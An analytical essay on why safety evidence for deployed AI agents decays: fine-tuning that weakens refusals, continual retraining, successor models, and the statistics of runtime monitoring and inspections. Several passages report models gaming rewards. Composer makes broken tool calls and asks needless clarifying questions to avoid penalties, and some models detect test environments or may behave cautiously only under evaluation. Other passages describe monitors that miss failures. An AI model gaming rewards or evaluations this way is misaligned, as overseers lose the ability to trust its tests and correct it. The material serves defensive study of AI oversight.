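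Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. Microsoft had described problems in sessions three times that long. The limit had little effect on most users, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that Microsoft raised the limits within days to six turns per session and 60 per day.

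Developers can set a cap like this without understanding much about why long sessions go wrong, but it helps only if length is part of the cause. The later cases show other weaknesses. A five-turn cap would not have protected Yue if one request to read her inbox was enough to trigger compaction, although a cap on the amount of text might have helped. A half-hour cap would have prevented the incident that took OpenAI's model an hour, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a model built for long tasks. Clearing the context during a conversation with someone in distress could remove the earlier messages that show why a later request is dangerous.

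### How much one case can establish

A single well-documented failure is enough to disprove a claim that a system never fails in that way. It can also show how the failure happened, which helps other developers decide what to test. It cannot show how often the failure happens. Nobody knows how many people gave OpenClaw the same instruction with equally large inboxes. If 100 did, one deletion would suggest a rate of about 1%, but if 100,000 did, it would suggest a rate of 1 in 100,000.

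Collecting more reports does not make them a reliable measure of how often incidents occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose operators say that its reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. A rise in reports about AI agents could mean that the agents have become less safe, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

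*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how cases drop out before they reach a public database. Someone must detect the harm and recognise that an AI system caused it. A record must survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If cases had a 50% chance of passing each of these six filters, only one in 64 would reach the database.

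Under the framework, we would expect databases to favour dramatic, clearly AI-related harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. Yue's case fits this description well. She worked in AI safety and had screenshots. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her post attracted close to 10 million views. A leak that nobody noticed would fail the first filter.

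This bias is especially serious for questions about long use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slowly accumulating harms such as dependency rarely produce a distinct event to report. Public records therefore probably miss many of the harms that only long use can cause.

Reports of even a famous case can differ on basic facts. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. The database entry is based on one press report, and its editors created it almost four months after the event.

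*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information. To find out whether length caused a failure, an investigator would need to know how much text was in the context, whether it had been compacted, and what the summary contained. Developers often have such records, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. OpenAI could trace what its long-running model had done because it was monitoring the sessions, but it did not publish the number of sessions.

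The firm with the office agent can count the failures its own employees report. If they reported three wrongful deletions in a month with 20,000 episodes, the observed rate would be about 1 in 6,700. The true rate could be much higher, because an employee who never looks for a deleted email will not report that it is missing.

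## Whether evidence survives a change of model

The firm's test results and incident counts describe the agent as it was during the episodes they cover, but the agent keeps changing. The developer may release a new model or fine-tune the current one by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Someone may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads first. The firm may connect a new tool, and the agent adds to its own memory every day.

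Any of these changes can break a validity condition. A proof about the payment gateway still holds after any of them, unless a new tool gives the agent another way to spend money. Evidence about the model's own behaviour is more fragile, because new text alone can change that behaviour. For example, the tool descriptions Gamage added made Qwen break a formatting rule far more often. A firm that gives its agent 20 new tools should therefore repeat its tests.

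### Stored memory and changed weights

When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, the software has usually saved the name and put it back into the context, without changing the model's weights. A model can also learn through changes to its weights, and then there is no separate note to read or delete.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) treats this difference as central to safety. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The paper slightly overstates the contrast. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, although the model then loses everything useful it has learned since. Deleting a false note is also harder if the agent has already copied it into many files.

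The Initiative considers an evaluation of a model with fixed weights valid until the next update. That is reasonable for the model by itself but too long for an agent with memory, because testers who began each episode with an empty memory never saw how the same weights behave after six months of accumulated notes.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the training examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from about 6% to 32%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 16%. Anyone relying on the original Llama's test results would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of about 50. *Preserving Safety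 During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Fraser and colleagues replicated the finding with Mistral-7B.

Qi and colleagues later offered an explanation. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, such as the opening words of a refusal, and further training can easily change them. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites research in which 100 adversarial examples were enough to undo extensive safety training. It also cites other research in which fine-tuned models drifted back towards their behaviour before safety training, and larger models drifted more.

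Companies often fine-tune a model several times, for a series of fields. *SafeAnchor* argues that the damage to safety compounds, which is plausible but does not follow from the results of a single round of fine-tuning alone. The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* builds on work by Ung and colleagues, who found more damage when task training came after safety training than when it came before. A developer who must do both therefore has some reason to do the safety training last.

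Safety behaviour can also survive. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested methods from continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. The models were LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and the new tasks were school mathematics, judging the sentiment of sentences, and programming. The methods preserved safety whether or not the training data contained harmful examples. DER gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. It stores earlier examples with the model's original outputs and trains the model to keep matching them. DER remained effective even when a large share of the new data was harmful.

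So the loss is avoidable, at least in small models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another method, which limits the damage by choosing which examples to train on. But a refusal rate that looks unchanged on a few hundred test requests is little evidence about failures that occur once in a million episodes, which are the kind the firm's guarantee concerns.

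### Models that learn while people use them

The Oxford Initiative's main concern is a model whose weights change during ordinary use. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject. Over six months, CodeBot learns more about breaking into systems from conversations with security researchers. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, the original evaluation no longer describes the current model.

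In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was "pretty far by AI timelines". A closely related method is already in commercial use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns the reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests edits, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

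Composer's weights are still fixed between releases, and each version has to pass Cursor's tests, so this is the usual cycle of training, testing and release, run very fast. At that speed, an outside evaluator who needed three weeks to test one version would finish about 100 versions later. The practice may also be in use close to the frontier. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the later Composer 2.5 as a rival to GPT-5.5 at coding, although Jackson and colleagues' results are for Composer 1.5.

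Two faults that Cursor found resemble CodeBot's drift. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the second fault through monitoring and changed the rewards to correct both. Neither fault did serious harm, but they show that training on live use can change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended.

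Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* also gives some support to the Initiative's worry about tests. In it, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulation to get a better reward.

### Limits on drift

The Initiative proposes that a deployed model should stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and be re-evaluated if it moves too far. Whether this works depends on how the developer measures distance.

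Comparing the two versions' weights is simple but unreliable. If 100 examples can undo safety training, a small change in the weights may cause a large change in behaviour. It is better to limit how much the versions' behaviour can differ. Suppose that, on every input, the chance of any kind of output differs between the two versions by at most δ (delta). The new version's failure rate can then exceed the old one's by at most δ. This guarantee is weak for rare failures. If δ is 1 in 1,000, the office agent's failure rate could be 25,000 times its target of 1 in 25 million and still satisfy the limit.

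A limit on ratios suits rare failures better. If the new version is never more than r times as likely as the old one to choose any token, it is at most r^n times as likely to give any particular n-token answer. To ensure that no 1,000-token answer becomes more than twice as likely, r must be below about 1.0007. Nobody can check that for every context. In practice a developer would measure drift on a sample of inputs, which could miss the inputs where the behaviour has changed. A small measured drift is therefore poor evidence of safety, though a large one is a good reason to test again.

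The Initiative is right to measure from the tested version rather than the previous one. If each update could raise the failure rate by 1% over the update before, 100 updates could multiply the rate by 2.7. At Composer's fastest pace, 100 updates would take three weeks.

Its other proposals include logs of what the model learned, and a design that keeps safety behaviour in a stable part of the system while another part learns. The Initiative also suggests tracking the internal features that produce refusals, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes, though it acknowledges that no mature methods exist for following them through training. If a model that learns from all its interactions is constantly retested, it may learn to pass the tests.

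### Carrying a record over to a new version

Suppose the old version of the office agent completed 20,000 episodes without a serious failure, and the new version has completed 500. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so the 20,000 episodes would not count as evidence for the new version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict because small changes only rarely ruin a system's reliability.

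Their method combines the two records with φ (phi), the probability that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The old record can then raise confidence in the new version, but does not always. The firm must set φ before looking at either record. It also needs θ (theta), the probability that each version meets a demanding engineering goal. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumption consistent with those beliefs, as the confidence horizon does.

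Suppose the firm is 90% confident that each version fails in at most 1 in a million episodes, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. It wants to claim that the new version fails in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes. Under the least favourable assumption, there are four possible cases.

| Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate | Probability beforehand | Chance of both clean records |
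|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | φ + θ − 1 = 85% | 98% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 10,000 | 1 − φ = 5% | 95% |
| Just over 1 in 10,000 | Just over 1 in 10,000 | φ − θ = 5% | 13% |
| Fails every time | 1 in a million | 1 − φ = 5% | 0% |

The claim is true in the first and last cases, but the old version's clean record rules out the last. The firm's confidence in the claim is therefore

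(0.85 × 0.98) / (0.85 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13) ≈ 94%.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the second case, in which an excellent agent was replaced by a mediocre one. When φ is higher than θ, the size of that case is 1 − φ, so the result depends heavily on φ.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Confidence in the claim after 500 clean episodes | Clean episodes of the new version needed for 95% |
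|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.2% | About 8,900 |
| 91% | 90.1% | About 7,900 |
| 95% | 93.9% | About 2,600 |
| 99% | 97.6% | None |
| Old record ignored | 90.4% | About 7,500 |

When φ is 99%, the old record provides nearly all the support for the safety guarantee, but at 91% the firm would do slightly better to ignore that record. Between 10% and 90%, the exact value of φ makes no difference, because φ is then no higher than the confidence in the engineering goal.

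A very long record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. With φ at 95% and 500 new episodes, confidence peaks at 94.4% when the old record has about 46,000 clean episodes, and falls to 71% when it has two million. A record that long suggests that the old version failed less than once in a million episodes, and nothing the firm has stated rules out that the new version is worse whenever the old one was that good. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this belief absurd. They advise assessors who encounter it to look for knowledge that the stated assumptions leave out, and warn against choosing assumptions just because they give the best result.

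Some changes justify a high φ. If the firm adds an independent check that can only block the agent's actions, nearly every failure that gets past the check would also have happened without it. Repairs to known faults are less certain, but the firm can look at past projects to see how often such repairs made things worse. A new set of weights is the hardest case. Given the fine-tuning experiments, the firm should not assume that an update leaves refusals intact unless the developer has taken steps to preserve them. To estimate φ from earlier updates, the firm would have to know whether each one raised the rate of some very rare failure, and it cannot measure that rate. The 90% confidence in the engineering goal would also be hard to justify for a language model.

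### Safe models that build safe models

A more ambitious hope is that safety could pass down a whole line of models. If the first model is safe, and each safe model produces or checks a safe successor, then by induction every model in the line is safe. This kind of argument works for the payment gateway's spending limit because each step is certain to preserve the limit.

If each handover is only probably successful, the argument weakens with every handover. For example, if each succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that twenty all succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. To keep that chance at 95%, each handover would need a success rate of about 99.7%.

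Independence between handovers is a strong assumption, because the 2% doubt may be about the method itself, which either works every time or fails at the first attempt. In that case, all twenty handovers would succeed with probability 98%. At the other extreme, if no two handovers could both fail, the probability would be 60%. Twenty handovers take ten years at two new models a year, but about four days at one version every five hours.

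### The Löbian obstacle

A model might try to remove the 2% by proving that its successor is safe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a difficulty with the most straightforward way of doing this, which arises when a system must trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

1. Let T be a set of axioms and rules of proof. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
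2. It considers building a successor that follows the same policy, also using T.
3. The first agent can't foresee everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in T that each action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove in T that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1.

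The agent can still approve individual actions that it has checked itself, but it can't give general approval to a successor whose reasoning it can't work through in advance. Getting such reasoning is the main reason to build a more capable successor. The agent could give the successor a weaker set of rules that it can show to be sound using T, but each later successor would need weaker rules than the one before.

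Successors may still be safe despite this obstacle, and people can still use rules they already trust to check a proof about a particular program, such as the gateway. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes certain agents that can use proofs to approve similar successors, provided they can first prove some convenient properties of their environment. "Tiling" means that a design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

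Another answer is to drop the demand for proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not constrain agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once in a fair environment, meaning one where an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and expected utility but no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

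Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that settles everything in one decision has no later self to trust. A second theorem covers agents that decide one situation at a time, but it also assumes that their separate choices never work against each other, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They present the results as preliminary sketches, far from practical advice. Tiling would also preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones. An agent that trusts its successor because it is 98% sure still faces a risk of error that accumulates with each handover.

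### Correcting errors between generations

The calculation for twenty handovers assumes that nobody catches an unsafe successor before release. Suppose instead that a review before each release catches 90% of unsafe successors and the developer fixes them. The chance of releasing an unsafe successor falls from 2% to 0.2% per generation, and the chance that all twenty are safe rises from 67% to 96%.

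The figure is similar if the developer corrects unsafe models after release. With an even chance of repairing an unsafe model at each new generation, the twentieth model is safe with probability 96%. But there is a 33% chance that at least one of the twenty was unsafe while people used it. That risk may be tolerable for a fault like Composer's unnecessary questions, which Cursor could correct, but not for a model that could do permanent damage in its first week.

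So correction can stop errors from accumulating as long as it keeps working, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of unsafe models as models become harder to understand. If they miss 10% of unsafe successors at first and another 5 percentage points in each generation, the chance that all twenty successors are safe is 79%, compared with 96% if the miss rate stays at 10%. If each model reviews the next, a single unsafe model that gets through could also approve others like it, so people, or checks that do not depend on the latest model, would have to be able to overrule it. As with limits on drift, reviewers should also compare each model with a fixed standard rather than with its predecessor.

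### How much AI research models do now

Models already do a good deal of the work on their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

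Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. A bias common to both models could distort the estimate, just as a shared blind spot could let one model approve another's faults. But the estimate has risen too much since February for a modest bias to explain the increase.

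OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents are still far from reliable. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports, from figures OpenAI published in November, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks that involved inference, the process of running a trained model.

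*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so each change of model there includes a human decision. But these people increasingly rely on code and experiments that earlier models produced.

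## Monitoring while the system runs

Tests done before release may not describe the system in use six months later. Monitoring gathers evidence about the current system, so the firm with the office agent does not have to justify a year-long guarantee on the first day. It can make a claim about only the next day and renew it each evening if monitoring has raised no alarm.

The risk still adds up. If each daily guarantee allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, 250 daily guarantees together allow about a 2.5% chance. Monitoring can only keep the daily risk from rising unnoticed, and to do that it has to raise an alarm soon after something goes wrong and raise few false alarms.

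A program can detect some changes without statistics by comparing the agent's model version, tools and permissions every minute with those in the safety argument. Changes in behaviour are harder to detect because the number of mistakes varies from day to day even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose 5% of test episodes contained a minor mistake, such as attaching an old version of a file, and reviewers now check 50 of the agent's 1,000 daily episodes. Even if the agent hadn't changed, they would find mistakes in four or more of those 50 episodes about one day in four.

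### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the firm sounds the alarm whenever that probability is below 5%, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the firm would run the test every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm would grow over time.

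*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers keep retesting all the data collected so far, shown in the middle column of the table. The last column shows that chance for a firm that tests only the new data each time, if the tests are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same calculation for monitors that check an agent several times during one task.

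| Number of checks | All data so far | New data only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Retesting all the data causes fewer false alarms because each result shares most of its data with the one before. Roughly, there is a new opportunity for a false alarm each time the amount of data doubles. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but these opportunities continue for as long as the monitoring does.

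*Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to notice when a language model that grades other models' answers starts grading differently. A common method, which repeats an ordinary test on recent data, reported a change in 75% of trials on one data set and 67% on another, although nothing had changed.

Pocock's remedy was to make the threshold for each test stricter. With five planned analyses, each must reach the 1.58% level to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In a lymphoma trial, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. That difference would have passed a single test at the 5% level, but it missed the stricter threshold at the last of five analyses. The method requires researchers to decide in advance how many times they will analyse the data, which a firm can't do if it plans to run an agent indefinitely.

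### Betting against the agent

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues that nobody can enforce a ban on looking at the data early, so statisticians should provide tests that stay valid whenever people look. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the agent is worse than the firm claims.

The firm claims that at most 5% of episodes contain a minor mistake. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each reviewed episode. If it contains a mistake, the money doubles. If not, the gambler keeps 18/19 of it. At a mistake rate of exactly 5%, the average result of betting $1 is

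0.05 × $2 + 0.95 × $18/19 = $1.

At a lower rate, the gambler loses on average. So if the firm's claim is true, the gambler's money cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the firm checks the total after every episode for ten years and sounds the alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is still at most 5%. The episodes need not be independent, as long as the chance of a mistake in the next one never exceeds 5%, whatever happened before.

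If the mistake rate rises to 10%, the money typically grows by about 2% per episode and reaches $20 after about 145 reviewed episodes, or three days. If the rate rises only to 7%, the money tends to shrink slowly. Lucky streaks will probably still carry it to $20, but the alarm has roughly a one in four chance of never sounding. A more cautious gambler, who wins 40% on a mistake and loses about 2% otherwise, would detect a rate of 7% after about 800 episodes. Splitting the starting money among several gamblers makes it possible to look for both large and small changes.

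A long period of good behaviour can also delay the alarm. After 1,000 episodes at the normal rate of 5%, the first gambler typically has less than a ten-millionth of a dollar left. If the rate then rises to 10%, reaching $20 takes about 950 episodes, or 19 days. The firm could give the gambler a new dollar every month, but each restart is another chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the year at 5%, the firm would have to raise the target from $20 to $240. At the 10% rate, a gambler starting with a new dollar takes about 265 episodes to reach that target.

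The firm also has to choose a claim worth testing. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that testing whether a system exactly matches a model learned from data is uninformative because an alarm is almost certain. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends ignoring changes that do little harm. If employees start asking about the summer party instead of the budget, the agent's inputs have changed, but the firm has no reason to stop the agent.

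### How well monitors work on AI systems

In *Who Drifted*, the betting method had a false-alarm rate of about 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the changes, depending on the change and the data set. It needed correct grades for only a fraction of the answers. Correct grades are often the scarcest resource because someone has to check the system's work.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a model when only a small number of its answers have been checked. A second model grades the unchecked answers, and the method uses the checked ones to correct for that model's bias. It raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of the average error rate since launch exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

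The test used a small language model that answered questions from several public benchmarks, with one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only checked answers. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, it sounded at about step 450. In separate trials without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step.

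Even with the second model's help, the alarm came about 300 steps and 4,800 questions after the change. Some of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch, because earlier good results offset recent bad ones. If the same change had come at step 2,000, the average would have taken about 800 steps to pass the limit instead of 80.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor an answer or conversation as it unfolds. A separate verifier model scores each step, and an alarm sounds when a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples, so that false alarms stay within a chosen limit. On mathematics problems, when this simple method caught a wrong answer, it did so about halfway through. Monitors based on *E-valuator* (2025), which uses a form of the betting test, flagged wrong answers much later. One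 of these monitors also exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models tested when the limit was 5% or 10%. The betting test's guarantee requires correct odds, which *E-valuator* has to estimate from data.

The verifier mattered more than the statistics. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all the harmful answers in one data set with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another with a general-purpose safety model. When they replaced the mathematics verifier with the answering model's own confidence, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a worse result. The best monitor in one experiment detected 6.7% of changes with false alarms held to 5%, which is little better than raising alarms at random.

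A monitor can also look good on average but fail at the threshold a firm would use. Gao tested one that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will obey instructions planted by an outsider. Given one unsafe and one safe attempt, it ranked the unsafe one as more dangerous about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases, so the result is weak evidence about the exact detection rate, but it is still a reason not to rely on the 92%.

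Setting a threshold also takes data. Gao calculates that a firm needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The rule of three gives a similar figure, 60. The calculation doesn't cover how many unsafe cases the monitor will catch.

The betting test and the method of Zhang and colleagues also limit only false alarms, so a monitor that never sounded would satisfy that limit. The firm needs a limit on missed failures to renew its guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues show how to set one, but their method causes more false alarms and needs labelled examples of failures that resemble future ones. The firm saw no serious failures in its 500 test episodes, so it has no examples of the failures it most wants to catch.

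### A risk budget for the next T steps

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the risks from an AI system's data, hardware and model, and intervenes if any of them exceeds its limit, for example by cutting off an unreliable source of documents. It is meant to guarantee that all three risks will stay within their limits for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

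There are 3T occasions on which a risk could exceed its limit. The simplest version of the budget allows each a probability of δ/(3T), which keeps the chance of any risk exceeding its limit to at most δ. With δ at 5% and a horizon of 100 steps, each risk may have at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding its limit at each step, or 1 in 60,000 if the horizon is 1,000 steps.

The guarantee depends on two difficult assumptions. The true chance of a breach must not exceed the system's estimate by more than a known margin, and that margin must be smaller than the allowed 1 in 6,000. There must also always be a permitted intervention that brings the estimated chance low enough. By the rule of three, showing that a chance is below 1 in 6,000 takes about 18,000 trials without a breach, and here nobody can observe the risks directly.

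Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that a developer would have to establish these assumptions for each deployment, and that they have not tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmarks. Their bound on detection delay also assumes the monitor uses the correct new conditions as soon as the change happens, which comes close to assuming it has already detected the change. The false-alarm bound applies to each step separately, so false alarms still accumulate over repeated checks.

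CENTRY is useful for writing down a short-term guarantee and its conditions, but renewing the guarantee doesn't reset the risk already taken. Ten consecutive horizons that each allow a 5% risk could carry a total risk of up to 50%.

### Sixty thousand actions before the alarm

Suppose an automated system takes 10,000 actions an hour and develops a fault that makes 1 in 1,000 of them harmful. If an alarm goes off six hours later, the system will have taken 60,000 actions, about 60 of them harmful. If someone then needs another hour to read the alert and stop the system, it will take about ten more harmful actions.

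A firm can shorten the second delay by having the alarm trigger a response without waiting for a person. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible responses, including switching to a fallback and suspending a feature. OpenAI's trajectory monitor, for instance, can pause a session. The drawback is that false alarms then interrupt work.

The first delay is harder to reduce, because the monitor needs evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studied how soon a detector can flag that a language model has begun making things up. Under the paper's assumptions, no detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can have a delay below about 1.3 tokens. The best one tested took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. That may be fast enough to interrupt an answer before the user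 has read much of it.

Other alarms come too late to save much. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) used a betting test to monitor the training of AI models. The test raised no false alarms in 36 sound runs and caught a severe fault in 11 of 12 faulty ones, but the median alarm came at step 250 of 300.

### Which failures leave time to react

Monitoring extends a guarantee when the firm can tolerate the harm that could occur before the alarm takes effect. Wrong attachments meet this condition. If the office agent's mistake rate rises from 5% to 10%, the betting test takes about three days to detect the change. In that time, the agent makes about 150 more mistakes than usual. Reviewers can recognise these mistakes, and employees can usually correct them by sending the right file.

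An increase in rare failures is much harder to detect. Suppose the rate of serious failures rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 episodes to 1 in 10,000. Reviewers who check 50 episodes a day would need 200 working days, on average, to see the first one. The firm could instead have a program check all 1,000 daily episodes, but with a 5% false-alarm rate, the program would flag about 50 harmless episodes a day. Even if it caught every serious failure, only about one alarm in 500 would be real, and reviewers might stop checking the alarms carefully.

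The firm may be able to monitor a more common warning sign, such as payment requests that the gateway refuses. A sudden rise in refusals could reveal a confused agent long before an unapproved payment gets through. This works only if refusals and unapproved payments tend to rise together, and the firm would have too few unapproved payments to check that.

Hidden failures are even worse, because the firm could renew its guarantee every evening while the agent leaks confidential files without any reviewer noticing. Even if a reviewer notices a leak, catching it can only help prevent later leaks.

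Delaying actions can make some of these failures reversible. If an alarm usually takes six hours to go off, the firm could hold payments for a day and cancel the suspicious ones. This would also work for confidential email if the firm could detect leaks within minutes. But if detection takes three days, the firm would have to hold every message for at least that long, and few employees would want an email agent that slow.

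## Re-assessment at set intervals

Some faults never set off an alarm, so they stay in a system until somebody looks for them. The firm with the office agent could do a full re-assessment every quarter, in which testers attack the agent again, run long sessions and compare its permissions with those in the original safety argument. Engineers have long inspected safety equipment on a schedule, and a simple formula relates the time between inspections to the risk.

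### How long a hidden fault lasts

A shutdown valve in a chemical plant moves only in an emergency, so if it jams, nobody notices until somebody tests it or needs it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per day, and inspectors test the valve every T days and repair every fault. A fault can arise at any point between two tests, so it lasts T/2 days on average. The valve is therefore faulty about λT/2 of the time, which is also its chance of failing in an emergency at a random moment.

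If the valve's fault rate λ is 0.0001 a day, or one fault in about 27 years, and it is tested every 90 days, it is faulty 0.45% of the time. Testing twice as often would halve that.

Real tests miss some faults. Suppose the quarterly test finds only 70% of them, and the rest remain until a complete overhaul every 720 days. A missed fault then lasts 360 days on average, and the share of time for which the valve is faulty is

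0.7 × 0.0001 × 45 + 0.3 × 0.0001 × 360 ≈ 1.4%.

More than three-quarters of this comes from faults the test misses, so improving the test helps far more than running it more often.

| Test | Share of time the valve is faulty |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days, finds 70% of faults | 1.40% |
| Every 45 days, finds 70% | 1.24% |
| Every day, finds 70% | 1.08% |
| Every 90 days, finds 90% | 0.77% |

The office agent is harder to inspect than a valve because no known overhaul finds every fault in a language model. A fault that the quarterly tests miss may therefore last until it causes harm or the firm replaces the model. Hidden faults probably also arise more often, because people keep changing the agent's model, tools and permissions. If one arose every 100 days on average, the agent would be faulty about 34% of the time even if the quarterly tests found every fault. (The simple formula gives 45%,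 but it is accurate only when faults are rare compared with tests.) The firm would have to test about once a day to get back to 0.45%.

If most faults arrive with updates, the firm does better to test each update than to wait for a scheduled test. A quarterly test would find an update's faults an average of 45 days after the update, while a test before the update goes live would find them before they did any harm. Scheduled tests are still useful for catching changes that nobody reported, such as an administrator widening access to a folder.

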